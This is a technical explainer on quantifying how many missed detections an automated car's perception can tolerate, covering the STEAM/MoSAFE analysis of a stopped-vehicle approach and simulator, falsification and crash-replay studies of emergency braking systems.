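One missed frame is harmless, but a long enough run of them leaves the car without room to stop. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate the limit for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s. At ten frames a second, the approach lasts 150 frames, and missed frames can cause this crash only if there are at least 19 of them.

The calculation has two stages. The first is to work out how long the car can go without braking, whatever the reason. The second is to trace that result back through the driving policy and the tracker to the detector. This requires engineers to know exactly what passes from one component to the next, which is difficult when neural networks do most of the driving.

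### Adding time to the causal chain

ISO 21448 links a component's wrong output to hazardous behaviour, but it has no way to express how many wrong outputs it takes to cause that behaviour, or when they must occur. Czarnecki and Kuwajima add this in an error model called STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model. Its basic unit is the error sequence, a record of when a component errs during one approach and by how much. An error pattern is a set of such sequences. For example, the pattern "at least two seconds of missed detections during the approach" includes sequences with one long gap and sequences with many short ones.

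STEAM describes the behaviour of the whole car in the same way. A car that brakes slightly too gently, or briefly stops braking, departs from its intended behaviour without being dangerous. The departure becomes hazardous only when it exceeds a certain size or duration, and the analyst has to find that limit for each road situation.

What counts as an error depends on the component. For a detector, analysts can compare the output with the obstacle's true position. Software that predicts what other drivers will do has no single correct answer, but it makes an error if it rules out a turn that another car might plausibly make. For planning software, analysts measure how far an action departs from the desired policy.

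The accompanying method, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), calculates these boundaries from models of the car and the road. Earlier work also used models to analyse hazards. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues, 2015) reports on a 2012 project at the Technical University of Munich that analysed the drive train of a truck. The researchers described parts such as the clutch and wheel brakes with simple qualitative models, and software worked out which faults could cause hazards such as unintended acceleration. In *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (2018), Gleirscher and Kugele wanted the car to use such a model while driving. Their model tracks whether each hazard is inactive, active or mitigated, so that the car can plan a way back to a safe state.

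A detector may find the car ahead in most frames and miss it in some, so its errors are poorly described as a fault that is either present or absent, as a broken clutch is. *The missing link* (2021), an earlier paper from Czarnecki's group, therefore defined hazardous patterns of misperception, which are sequences of perception errors that lead to a crash in a given situation. STEAM extends this idea from perception to every component.

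### Interrupting the brakes

MoSAFE starts with a model that contains only the road, the car's motion and the driving policy. The stopped vehicle is again 117.5 metres ahead, and the policy keeps recalculating the braking needed to stop the car 5 metres short of it. The policy then acts as follows.

| Distance to the vehicle | Required braking or speed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 m | Below 1 m/s², car slower than its set speed | Accelerate at 1 m/s² |
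| More than 5 m | Below 1 m/s², car at its set speed | Hold speed |
| More than 5 m | From 1 to 8 m/s² | Brake at the required level |
| More than 5 m | Above 8 m/s² | Brake at 8 m/s² |
| 5 m or less | Car still moving | Brake at 8 m/s² |
| 5 m or less | Car stationary | Stay stopped |

Without errors, the car brakes at a steady 1 m/s² for 15 seconds and stops where it should. The abrupt changes between rows would make the ride jerky, so a real policy would smooth them. Its average braking would still have to stay close to the required level.

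Czarnecki and Kuwajima then add to the model a switch that can interrupt the braking in any 0.1-second time step. While the switch is on, the car behaves as it would on an empty road, accelerating at 1 m/s² up to its set speed of 15 m/s and then holding that speed. This is harsher than only releasing the brakes, and it is realistic for speed control because a policy that no longer detects an obstacle accelerates toward the set speed.

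For each impact speed, they calculate the shortest total interruption that could produce it. They then convert the impact speed into a severity class, using statistics on injuries to belted people in the front seats of the moving car.

| Severity | Impact speed | Total interruption that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s |
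| S3 | 10.3 to 15 m/s | 3.57 to 7.83 s |

An interruption shorter than 1.97 seconds cannot cause contact. A longer one causes contact only if it comes at a bad moment. An interruption at least as long as the table lists is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for a crash of the corresponding severity.

The severity classes are conservative because the calculation assumes that the moving car loses all its speed in the crash, and the injury statistics depend on this change in speed. The assumption is nearly true if the car hits a heavy lorry, but if it hits a car of equal mass, its speed changes by only about half as much. An impact at 15 m/s then changes the car's speed by 7.5 m/s, which belongs in S1 instead of S3. The classes do not cover people in the stopped vehicle.

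### Where the 1.97 seconds come from

The interruption is most dangerous quite late in the approach. To find the exact moment, suppose the car has slowed to a speed *u* when an interruption of length *τ* begins. It has been braking at 1 m/s², so it is still *u*²/2 metres from its intended stopping point.

During the interruption, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² and travels *uτ* + *τ*²/2 metres. It is then moving at *u* + *τ* and needs another (*u* + *τ*)²/16 metres to stop at full braking. Subtracting the distance it had available gives the overrun beyond the intended stopping point:

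overrun = *uτ* + *τ*²/2 + (*u* + *τ*)²/16 − *u*²/2

If the interruption comes early, *u* is large and so is the last term, because the car still has plenty of road in which to recover. If it comes very late, the car is barely moving and doesn't travel far before the brakes return. The overrun is greatest where its derivative with respect to *u* is zero:

*τ* + (*u* + *τ*)/8 − *u* = 0, which gives *u* = 9*τ*/7

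Substituting this speed into the formula gives an overrun of 9*τ*²/7. The car touches the vehicle ahead when the overrun equals the 5-metre gap, so *τ*² = 35/9 and *τ* is 1.97 seconds.

At that moment the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h, and is 8.2 metres from the stopped vehicle. In the next 1.97 seconds it covers 6.9 metres and speeds up to 4.5 m/s. It then has 1.3 metres left, exactly the distance it needs to stop when braking at 8 m/s².

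The initial speed of 15 m/s does not appear in the result. A car approaching at 30 m/s could also tolerate an interruption of just under 1.97 seconds, provided its detection range were long enough for the same gentle braking. A longer interruption, however, could lead to a much faster impact.

Longer interruptions need a different formula, because the car can reach the obstacle while it is still accelerating. If the interruption begins at speed *u* and lasts until impact, the car hits the obstacle at √(2*u*² + 10). An impact at 7.8 m/s requires a starting speed of 5.04 m/s and an interruption of 2.76 seconds, which matches the table. For an impact at 10.3 m/s, the starting speed is 6.93 m/s, but the interruption lasts only 3.37 seconds. The published 3.57 seconds would produce an impact at about 11.1 m/s, so the boundary of the most severe class seems to be 0.2 seconds too high. The limit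 for contact is unaffected. An interruption of 4.63 seconds is enough for an impact at the full 15 m/s.

### Why one interruption can stand for several

Braking can fail more than once during an approach, and 150 time steps allow too many combinations of failures to check one by one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid this with a theorem that for any set of separate interruptions, a single interruption of the same total length can produce an impact at least as fast. Their paper does not include the proof. By this theorem, the impact speed from the worst single interruption is an upper limit for all combinations with the same total length.

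This is because the car brakes between interruptions, and brakes harder than it did before. Suppose a one-second interruption begins when the car has slowed to 5 m/s, 12.5 metres before its stopping point. It ends with the car moving at 6 m/s with 7 metres left, so the policy commands braking of 2.6 m/s². Even if a second one-second interruption follows at the worst moment after some braking, the car overruns by about 3 metres and stops 2 metres from the vehicle ahead. A single two-second interruption, at the worst moment for it, makes the car overrun by 5.1 metres and hit the vehicle ahead.

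In the paper's example, the brakes fail for 1.9 seconds and later for another 2.1 seconds. The first failure raises the required braking from 1 to 2 m/s². After the second, the car brakes as hard as it can but still hits the vehicle at 6 m/s. A single 2.39-second failure at the worst moment has the same effect as these two failures, which total 4.0 seconds.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore describe the danger only by the total duration of the interruptions. At 0.1 seconds per step, 1.97 seconds contain 19 complete steps, so they treat every sequence with 19 or more interrupted steps as hazardous. This includes many harmless sequences, such as those whose interruptions fall early in the approach, when the car still has time to make up for them. But the description fits in one line and includes every sequence that leads to contact.

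### Reasoning back to the detector

After identifying the dangerous interruptions, the analyst has to find the detection errors that could cause them. For this, Czarnecki and Kuwajima adapt the weakest precondition, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1975 for reasoning about programs. The weakest precondition of a result is the broadest condition on a program's input that guarantees the result. Programmers normally start from a result they want, but here the result is an error pattern at a component's output. The weakest precondition is then the set of all error sequences at the component's input that would cause that pattern.

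The set must include every sequence that leads to a crash, because a limit on some sequences does not make a crash from an overlooked one any less likely.

The analysis moves backwards, one component at a time:

- **Driving policy.** When the tracker reports no vehicle, the policy receives the detector's maximum range as the distance ahead. In the example this range is longer than 117.5 metres, so the required braking comes out below 1 m/s² and the policy accelerates or holds its speed. This is exactly what the switch in the first model does. Each step in which the tracker reports nothing produces one interrupted step, and with correct distance and speed nothing else does. The dangerous pattern at the tracker's output is therefore again 19 or more steps out of 150.
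- **Tracker.** Because the tracker drops a vehicle only after several consecutive misses, it can hide missed frames from the policy, but in this model it never adds any. For 19 steps without a vehicle at its output, it needs at least 19 missed frames at its input.
- **Detector.** The analysis stops at the neural network, and engineers have to measure how often it misses a car 19 times.

The limit for the detector is therefore the same as for the brakes, and fewer than 19 missed frames cannot cause this crash. For the tracker, this is a deliberate overestimate of the danger, because the exact weakest precondition would have to specify how the misses are grouped, and the formula would be complicated. For example, if the detector misses every second frame, it misses 75 of 150 frames, but the tracker never loses the vehicle once it has found it, and the car brakes normally. The simple pattern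 still counts this sequence as hazardous.

The overestimate is safe because every dangerous sequence fits the simple pattern. Crashes can therefore be no more frequent than the pattern, and an engineer who makes the pattern rare enough also makes crashes rare enough. However, a good detector with many scattered misses may fail the test. When Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on real driving software in a simulator, the software tolerated more missed frames than the model predicted.

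The numbers depend on the software. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same stopped-car situation with a tracker that drops a vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and calculates that five more lead to a crash. This pattern covers only misses in consecutive frames, so a detector is not judged unsafe for scattered misses.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes an emergency braking system for aircraft that accepts that an airfield sign is present only after the detector has found it in a minimum number of images. Even scattered misses can prevent this confirmation, so the dangerous pattern is too few detections. An analyst therefore cannot apply one system's tolerable number of misses to another without examining the software that follows the detector.

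### Weak braking and combined errors

Braking too weakly is much less dangerous than not braking at all. Czarnecki and Kuwajima reduce the policy's calculated braking by 14 per cent throughout the approach. The car starts to brake almost 16 metres late, because the reduced figure takes longer to reach the 1 m/s² at which braking starts. The policy then keeps recalculating from the true distance and speed, so it soon requests stronger braking to make up any shortfall. The car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres.

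Even a 50 per cent reduction leads to an overshoot of less than 2 metres. The equations give about 0.9 metres. The car starts to brake 56 metres from its stopping point and gradually increases its braking to the maximum. The policy can't make this correction during an interruption, because it no longer has a distance to calculate from.

The result applies to calculation errors, but not to worn brakes or an icy road. The model assumes the car can still brake at 8 m/s² when the policy finally commands it. If the road allows only 4 m/s², recalculating does not help once the car has reached the limit.

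A speed reading that is too low can cause weak braking. Required braking depends on the square of the speed, so a reading 7.3 per cent too low reduces the calculated braking by 14 per cent. The speed measurement and the detector can also err during the same approach, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a fault tree to combine these errors. Each node in their tree is an error pattern, such as "the tracker reports no vehicle in 19 or more of 150 steps", whereas nodes in an ordinary fault tree are events such as "sensor has failed". Most arrows between nodes represent causes. A second kind of arrow marks an overestimate, where a simpler pattern includes all the dangerous sequences and some harmless ones.

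The top of the tree is hazardous braking, which can arise in three ways: the tracker loses the vehicle for too long while the speed reading is nearly correct, the speed reading is far too low while the tracker works well enough, or both go wrong together. The limit on lost steps has to be slightly stricter than before, since even a small speed error uses up some of the margin. If the two errors are rare and independent, they are so unlikely to occur together that the analyst can neglect the third branch and add the probabilities of the other two.

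Czarnecki and Kuwajima state that the two errors are independent in their system. That may not hold in heavy rain, which can hide a vehicle from a camera and also make the wheels slip during braking. When the wheels slip, a wheel sensor reads too low a speed. The probability of the third branch would then be higher than the product of the two error probabilities.

*The Sotif Meta-Algorithm* (Wagner, Carlson and Dwyer, 2025) combines quantitative fault trees with STPA and with statistical comparisons between simulation and reality. It also reports updates to the method after it was used in deploying commercial autonomous vehicles.

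### How sensitive the limit is

The figure of 19 frames belongs to one car in one situation. Repeating the derivation with other values shows which assumptions it depends on.

| Change to the example | Shortest interruption that leads to contact |
|---|---|
| None | 1.97 s |
| Road allows braking at only 4 m/s² | 1.73 s |
| Car aims to stop 2 m from the vehicle ahead, not 5 m | 1.25 s |
| Car holds its speed during the interruption and does not accelerate | 2.96 s |
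| Car brakes as late as possible at 8 m/s², as an AEB system might | 0.33 s |

Grip has surprisingly little effect, because the worst moment comes at low speed. The gap the car aims to leave matters more. If a detector constantly overestimates the distance by 3 metres, the car aims for a point 2 metres from the obstacle instead of 5. Recalculating doesn't correct this error, because every new calculation contains it.

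One constraint from the STPA of adaptive cruise control was that, after losing track of a vehicle, the car must not accelerate until it has evidence that the lane is clear. If the car held its speed instead of accelerating, it would tolerate 29 missed frames with the same detector, which is ten frames, or a full second, more than before.

The last row quantifies the difference between speed control and AEB. A car that starts full braking at the last possible moment has only its 5-metre gap as a safety margin. At 15 m/s it covers that distance in a third of a second, so missing four frames at the start of braking is enough to cause a collision.

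### What the model leaves out

Simple equations of motion work well for a straight approach, but less well for a car braking and swerving at its limits or for road users reacting to one another. Czarnecki and Kuwajima report that the method also worked for a slower vehicle merging in front, a vehicle ahead braking hard, unintended acceleration behind another vehicle and a failure to yield at a junction, but they do not include those results. For more complex situations, they expect analysts will need large numbers of simulations, which give no guarantee.

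The case study also analyzes only errors that make the car brake too little. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses similar equations to calculate both the hardest braking that a missed detection would make necessary and the unnecessary loss of speed that a persistent false detection would cause. Whether false braking leads to harm depends on the vehicle behind, so a model like the stopped-car one would need to include that vehicle.

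The model assumes that missed frames are the only measurement errors, and that the tracker supplies the exact distance and the brakes respond as soon as the detector finds the vehicle again. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception system's output for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, and the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision.

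A controller like this weakens the argument about the tracker, which depends on the tracker never adding missed frames. If the tracker waits for several detections before it trusts a vehicle that has reappeared, it adds missed frames after every loss. The limit of 19 then holds only if the tracker hides at least as many missed frames as it adds. Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend accounting for such delays by lengthening the interruption, and did so for the software they tested.

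Stating the sensing assumption is still an improvement on common practice. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) reviews the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems and finds that many analyses seem to assume accurate sensing without stating it. One exception allows a limited number of missing measurements in every window of a given length, the same kind of condition as fewer than 19 missed frames in 150.

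The model also leaves out the driver. This is correct for a driverless car, but a driver supervising adaptive cruise control might notice the car accelerating towards a stationary vehicle and brake. The calculation gives the time available to do this, but not how many drivers would brake within it.

### Cars driven by neural networks from end to end

The backward analysis needs an output that engineers can read at each step. For example, "no vehicle within range" has a definite meaning, so an analyst can work out how the policy will respond to it. End-to-end driving models learn to turn camera images directly into a planned path or a driving command. Some have separate modules for tracking, prediction and planning, but these modules exchange long lists of learned numbers. Engineers can translate part of this information into objects and distances, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider the translation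 incomplete and conclude that their method does not apply to systems made up mainly of neural networks.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) supports them with later work on UniAD, an end-to-end model with such modules. It examines collisions with objects that the model had failed to detect. A separate monitor that reads the model's internal numbers could still predict some of these collisions, and the planner still attended to road users that the tracker had missed. In the stopped-car model, a vehicle missing from the tracker's output always interrupts the braking, but in UniAD it may not, because information about the vehicle can reach the planner by another route. A count of missed detections would therefore be a poor guide to what the car will do.

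The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public work on end-to-end driving reports better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees, and that formal verification is much less developed than testing.

Some researchers are trying to interpret the internal numbers. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) connects them to concepts that people understand and finds that the models' predictions often depend on learned correlations that need not reflect real causes. It also shows how to adjust a model's behaviour without retraining, but describes a full understanding of the concepts and their interactions as "a largely open research problem". *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies techniques from research on language models to a planner that has no labelled intermediate outputs. To derive a weakest precondition, an analyst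 would have to find a concept such as "vehicle ahead" inside the network and also show that the information reaches the planner by no other route.

Another option is to keep some of the connections between modules readable. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes architectures that are trained as a whole but keep these connections interpretable, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a research agenda for formal contracts at such points. The mathematics is further along for systems that have such a connection. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) replaces the perception network with a compact table of error probabilities for each environmental condition, measured on recorded data. The method then calculates a limit on the probability of error for the whole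 system, even when conditions change along the way. The examples are an aircraft on a taxiway and a simulated model racing car. The method resembles MoSAFE's treatment of the detector and also depends on a perception output with a known meaning.

Engineers can also leave the network as it is and check its final command. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds a module with explicit traffic rules that corrects the command when a rule applies, and reports a 15 per cent rise in task success. Each correction has an identifiable reason, which helps investigators. But the module relies on the driving model's own signals about the scene. If those signals leave out a stopped car, a rule about keeping a safe distance cannot correct the command, so the analyst still has to calculate how many missed frames the car can tolerate.

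Another approach is to treat the whole model as one component and test it from outside. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, did this at NVIDIA with Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a path and writes a short explanation for it. They altered the images in 1,996 recorded driving clips with noise, fog or changes in brightness, and measured how much noise was needed to increase the model's average path error by 15 per cent.

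The model's noise tolerance was 50 for following a vehicle and 70, the highest level tested, for stop signals. This difference is uncertain, since only 56 per cent of the statistical resamples supported the higher figure for stop signals. The results show more clearly that lower tolerance does not imply larger deviations. The model tolerated less noise in lane keeping than at stop signals, but among the cases where noise changed its explanation, 2.9 per cent of those in lane keeping fell into the two groups with the largest deviations, compared with 11.8 per cent at stop signals.

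The explanations seem to provide only part of the readable connection that MoSAFE needs. The planned path deviated about five times as much when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same, but complete rewrites came with no larger deviations than partial edits. The text can therefore serve as a warning, but it does not indicate how far the car will depart from its path.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured deviations from recorded paths, without collisions or near misses, so their limits do not show which errors would cause a crash. The first stage of MoSAFE could supply limits that do, because it does not depend on how the driving system works internally. A tester could drive an end-to-end model towards a stopped vehicle in a simulator, record the total time it fails to brake when it should, and compare that time with the limit calculated for that car. This would show whether an interruption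 in braking was long enough to be dangerous, but not which part of the network to improve.

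## Testing the features in simulators

A simulator runs some or all of a car's driving software in a virtual world, where engineers can crash the car repeatedly. They use simulators in three main ways. In error injection, they alter the data passing between two components, for example by deleting a vehicle from the detector's output, and observe what the car does. In falsification, a program searches for inputs, such as speeds, positions or images, that make the car break a safety rule. In crash replay, engineers reconstruct recorded crashes and add the feature to one of the cars to see whether it would have prevented the collision.

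Each design has a limitation. Error injection shows what follows from a detector error, but not how often the detector makes one. A search can prove that a crash is possible, but it cannot rule out crashes on inputs that were not tested. Replay uses situations that really occurred, but because all of them ended in a crash, it cannot show how often the feature would brake unnecessarily.

### Checking the missed-frame limit on real software

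Czarnecki and Kuwajima used error injection to check MoSAFE, their method for calculating how many missed frames a car can tolerate. They ran WISE-ADS, driving software from the University of Waterloo, in a simulator with a detailed model of a 2015 Lincoln MKZ. The software detects objects in lidar data with a neural network and uses conventional programs for tracking, planning and control. The real car had braked on a test track much as the model did in the simulator.

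They first fitted their equations to this car by measuring its braking, acceleration and reaction delays in simulation. An undisturbed approach to the stopped vehicle took 56 frames, compared with 150 in the worked example. The fitted model predicted that, before first detecting the vehicle, the car could fail to detect it in up to seven frames and still be safe. After the first detection, the tracker would cover nine more missed frames, raising the limit to 16.

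Czarnecki and Kuwajima then deleted the stopped vehicle from the messages between the detector and the tracker for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, at the most dangerous moment according to the model. They ran each length 100 times. The car never hit the vehicle with 23 missed frames, but hit it in 17 per cent of runs with 24 and in every run with 27. All 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer.

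Excluding the nine frames that the tracker bridges, the real software tolerated 14 lost frames, twice as many as the model allowed. The model was more cautious mainly because it assumes that the car accelerates as hard as its speed control allows whenever it loses track of the vehicle ahead, whereas the car in the simulator accelerated more gently. This difference could plausibly explain the gap of seven frames, since in the worked example a car that held its speed tolerated 29 missed frames instead of 19. An engineer who relied on the model alone would have demanded a better detector than this car needs in this situation.

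For their safety argument, Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the higher figure, treating 24 or more misses within 56 frames as dangerous, whether or not the misses are consecutive. That limit comes from the simulator, because the model supports only 16 missed frames as safe. Even after a hundred runs without a collision, the true collision rate could be up to about 3 per cent. The most dangerous moment also came from the model, and a model that overstates the acceleration may place it slightly wrongly. At the software's actual worst moment, 23 missed frames might not be safe.

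The simulations included no scattered misses, based on the theorem that one long interruption is at least as dangerous as several short ones of the same total length. This assumption looks reasonable for this software, because the tracker can bridge up to nine missed frames per interruption, however long the interruption is.

### Vanishing, false and flickering detections

The tests on WISE-ADS covered one kind of error in one situation. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, from December 2025, covers several kinds of error in traffic situations including highway driving, queues and vehicles cutting in. It uses deliberately simple versions of AEB and adaptive cruise control. In 720 runs without added errors, the car had no collisions and made emergency stops only for real hazards. The researchers then introduced errors into the list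 of objects sent to the controllers.

| Error | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead vanishes for over 0.4 s on a highway | Collision in 27.3% of runs |
| Vehicle ahead vanishes in stop-and-go traffic | Gap below 1 m in 34.6% of runs (2.3% without errors) |
| Non-existent obstacle appears on a highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Distance overstated by 20% on a highway | Braking starts 0.5 s late on average |
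| Detection flickers on and off | Car alternates between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

An absence of 0.4 seconds is far shorter than the 1.97 seconds that speed control can tolerate in the worked example. It is close to the 0.33 seconds calculated for a car that brakes as late as possible, and the AEB in this study also acts late, when a collision is 1.2 seconds away. The match is only rough because the speeds and traffic differ. The 27.3 per cent figure applies only to drives in which the researchers had made the vehicle vanish, so it is not an estimate of how often a car with this software would crash. The paper does not give the number of runs behind the figure.

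In 72.6 per cent of the highway runs with false braking, the system detected the nonexistent obstacle for less than 0.3 seconds. When the researchers required a detection in three consecutive frames before an emergency stop, false braking fell by 63.7 per cent. This rule also delays braking for real obstacles. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers six metres while the system waits for the two extra frames.

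To reduce the harm from missed detections, a different safeguard slowed the car whenever its detections became unstable. Collisions on the highway fell from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent of runs, while journeys took 6.8 per cent longer. This safeguard goes further than the STPA constraint for adaptive cruise control, which only forbids the car to accelerate.

### Searching for a crash

People chose the errors in both of these studies, whereas falsification uses a search program to choose them. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) introduced this approach for cars with a learned detector in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, where they applied it to a model of an AEB system with a deep neural network.

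The search needs a safety rule that a computer can check. Dreossi and colleagues write it in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. For example, the rule might be that the distance to the vehicle ahead stays above zero. A falsifier can score each simulated run by how close it came to breaking the rule, and use the scores to choose what to simulate next.

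This works well when the input is a handful of numbers, such as the speeds and positions of two cars. A camera image contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and nearly all the combinations look like noise. Dreossi and colleagues therefore divide the problem between a falsifier and a separate analyser for the network. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe the procedure in three steps:

1. Run the conventional software with an ideal detector in place of the network, to find the range of scenes that matter in the situation. A few numbers describe each scene.
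2. Generate images that match these scenes but mislead the real network.
3. Search among these images for a sequence that makes the car crash.

For the stopped car, the combined search looks for a series of misleading images near the last point where braking could still prevent a collision. A test of the network alone would give equal weight to errors made 100 metres away.

Falsification and MoSAFE both treat the network separately from the software around it. A successful falsification search produces images that an engineer can inspect and perhaps add to the training data, while MoSAFE produces a limit on the number of misses, which applies whatever the images look like.

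Later methods use genetic algorithms, which combine and vary the most dangerous inputs found so far, or reinforcement learning. Some look for the most likely crash instead of any crash, and others estimate how probable a crash is. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider the methods that estimate probability the most relevant to a risk analysis. A search that allows any conditions, however unlikely, will find a crash for almost any car, and an engineer then has to know how often, if ever, drivers will meet those conditions.

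### Why automatic brakes fail in recorded crashes

Crash records supply conditions that drivers are known to have met. In *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025), all at the supplier Bosch, replayed 925 crashes from a German database of collisions with injuries. In each crash, the front of a car struck the side of another car or a bicycle, or was itself struck, in traffic like that at junctions. The records include the paths of both vehicles, anything that blocked the view, and how much grip the road had.

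The researchers gave one car a simulated AEB that brakes at up to 9 m/s², no earlier than 1.25 seconds before the predicted impact. The AEB prevented 36.4 per cent of the crashes with one camera and one radar, 33.9 per cent with only a camera, and 38.9 per cent with a camera and five radars. For each remaining crash, a program looked for the most probable reason the AEB had not prevented it. The table gives the three main reasons for the car with one radar.

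| Reason | Share of the 925 crashes |
|---|---|
| Road more slippery than the system assumed | 27.7% |
| System waited because the driver could still have swerved | 14.5% |
| System detected the other vehicle too late | 12.6% |

These groups can overlap because a crash on a slippery road may have a second cause. Smaller groups include crashes where the driver was accelerating, which prevented the AEB from acting, and crashes where a vehicle changed course at the last moment.

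Friction comes first because the AEB brakes at the last moment when full braking would still prevent the crash, and it calculates that moment for a dry road. From 15 m/s, a car braking at 9 m/s² stops in 12.5 metres. The average grip in these records allows only about 8 m/s², so the car needs 14.1 metres. The extra 1.6 metres exceed the system's half-metre safety margin. Grip had little effect on the tolerable interruption in the stopped-car calculation because the speed control had started braking gently much earlier.

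When Zimmermann and colleagues gave the system the true grip value and stopped it from waiting for a possible swerve, it prevented 62.3 per cent of the crashes. They made both changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The wait is meant to keep the system from braking when the driver is about to steer clear. Replay cannot measure the drawback of removing it, because none of the 925 records describes a driver who steered clear.

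The simulated sensors are also better than real ones. The system detects any vehicle within their view after 0.2 seconds and places it at its correct position. The "too late" cases are therefore caused only by walls, parked cars and narrow fields of view. A real detector would add cases where it failed to recognise something in view, such as a bicycle.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a gentler brake that uses position messages that the other vehicle sends by radio. It brakes at 4 m/s², less than half as hard as the AEB, but can start up to two seconds before impact, and it prevented 74.4 per cent of the crashes. When it could start no earlier than the AEB, 1.25 seconds before impact, it prevented 41.0 per cent. The early gentle brake and the AEB together prevented 88.3 per cent. These figures are too high for present traffic because they assume that every vehicle transmits and that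 all messages within range arrive, but they still show the benefit of braking earlier.

The choice of scenarios also affects the result. The same combination of brakes prevented every collision in the researchers' earlier simulations of standard right-angle crossings, where the other vehicle kept a constant speed. About one crash in nine remained in the simulations based on recorded drivers, who accelerated and steered.

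### Missed and needless braking in random encounters

To count needless braking, a simulation has to include encounters that end safely. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues generated such encounters at random in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (November 2026). They tested a monitor that checks the space an automated vehicle is about to drive through and stops the vehicle if the main system has missed something. The monitor has its own lidar and uses fixed rules.

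The researchers simulated 200,000 encounters with a braking vehicle ahead and 200,000 with a small target, about the size of a pedestrian, crossing the path. Speeds ranged from 3 to 30 km/h. They also simulated each encounter without any braking, to see whether a collision would follow, and with braking at the earliest possible moment, to see whether the car could have avoided it.

| | Vehicle ahead brakes | Target crosses |
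|---|---|---|
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Of these, monitor gave no brake command | 75 (0.05%) | 8,387 (24.2%) |
| Encounters that end well without braking | 18 | 71,497 |
| Of these, monitor braked needlessly | 4 | 799 (1.1%) |

In the 75 misses behind a braking vehicle, the approach was slow and the monitor's measures of urgency stayed below their thresholds until contact. The rate of needless braking in this group is uncertain because only 18 encounters were harmless.

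The monitor failed to respond to almost a quarter of the avoidable collisions with crossing targets. It scans ten times a second and usually needs several scans to confirm a danger, but a narrow target becomes urgent only when it is already close. Pan and colleagues accept these misses to keep needless stops rare, and expect the main system to deal with any pedestrian who is visible for longer. That is reasonable for a last resort, provided the main system does not tend to miss the same pedestrians.

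In the remaining three quarters, the system issued a brake command but did not always prevent a collision. On average, the command came 0.35 seconds before the car would have hit the target. The simulated brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and about 0.15 seconds more to build up force, which leaves almost no time to slow down. In many of these cases, the command probably reduced the impact speed without preventing the collision.

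The researchers tested the monitor's rules on distances and speeds with small random errors added independently at each scan. Such errors tend to cancel out. The test did not include the persistent errors that make a driving policy dangerous, such as a target that stays invisible for a second.

In a separate simulation of the same monitor, detecting an obstacle did not always prevent a collision. The researchers placed an obstacle at the outer edge of the car's path on bends of various radii and compared different ways of defining the area to monitor. With a simple slanted box, the monitor detected the obstacle in every trial, but the car still hit it in 36.1 per cent of them because the obstacle entered the box too late on tight bends. With an area shaped to the path of the car's body, the monitor also detected the obstacle in every trial, and there were no collisions.

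### SMIRK, a pedestrian brake with a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) measured how well a neural network recognises people, which the crash replay and the monitor test did not. The network is part of SMIRK, a pedestrian AEB that exists only in a simulator. Its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They published SMIRK's code, its training images and a complete safety case for its learned part. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

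They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages. Developers define the scope of the argument, set safety requirements for the learned component, and justify the data. They then show that the trained network meets the requirements, have it tested on data not used in its development, and test it inside the complete system. Each stage produces its own part of the argument, and the whole process requires 34 pieces of evidence.

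Borg and colleagues' safety case became large even though they kept the operational design domain very small: a rural road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

SMIRK's radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a detection network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. This network is YOLOv5s, a widely used type with about 7.5 million adjustable values. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few fixed rules remove impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

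The second network is an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar input. The developers added this check to stop SMIRK from braking for objects that the detector mistakes for people. Once the check rejects an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it.

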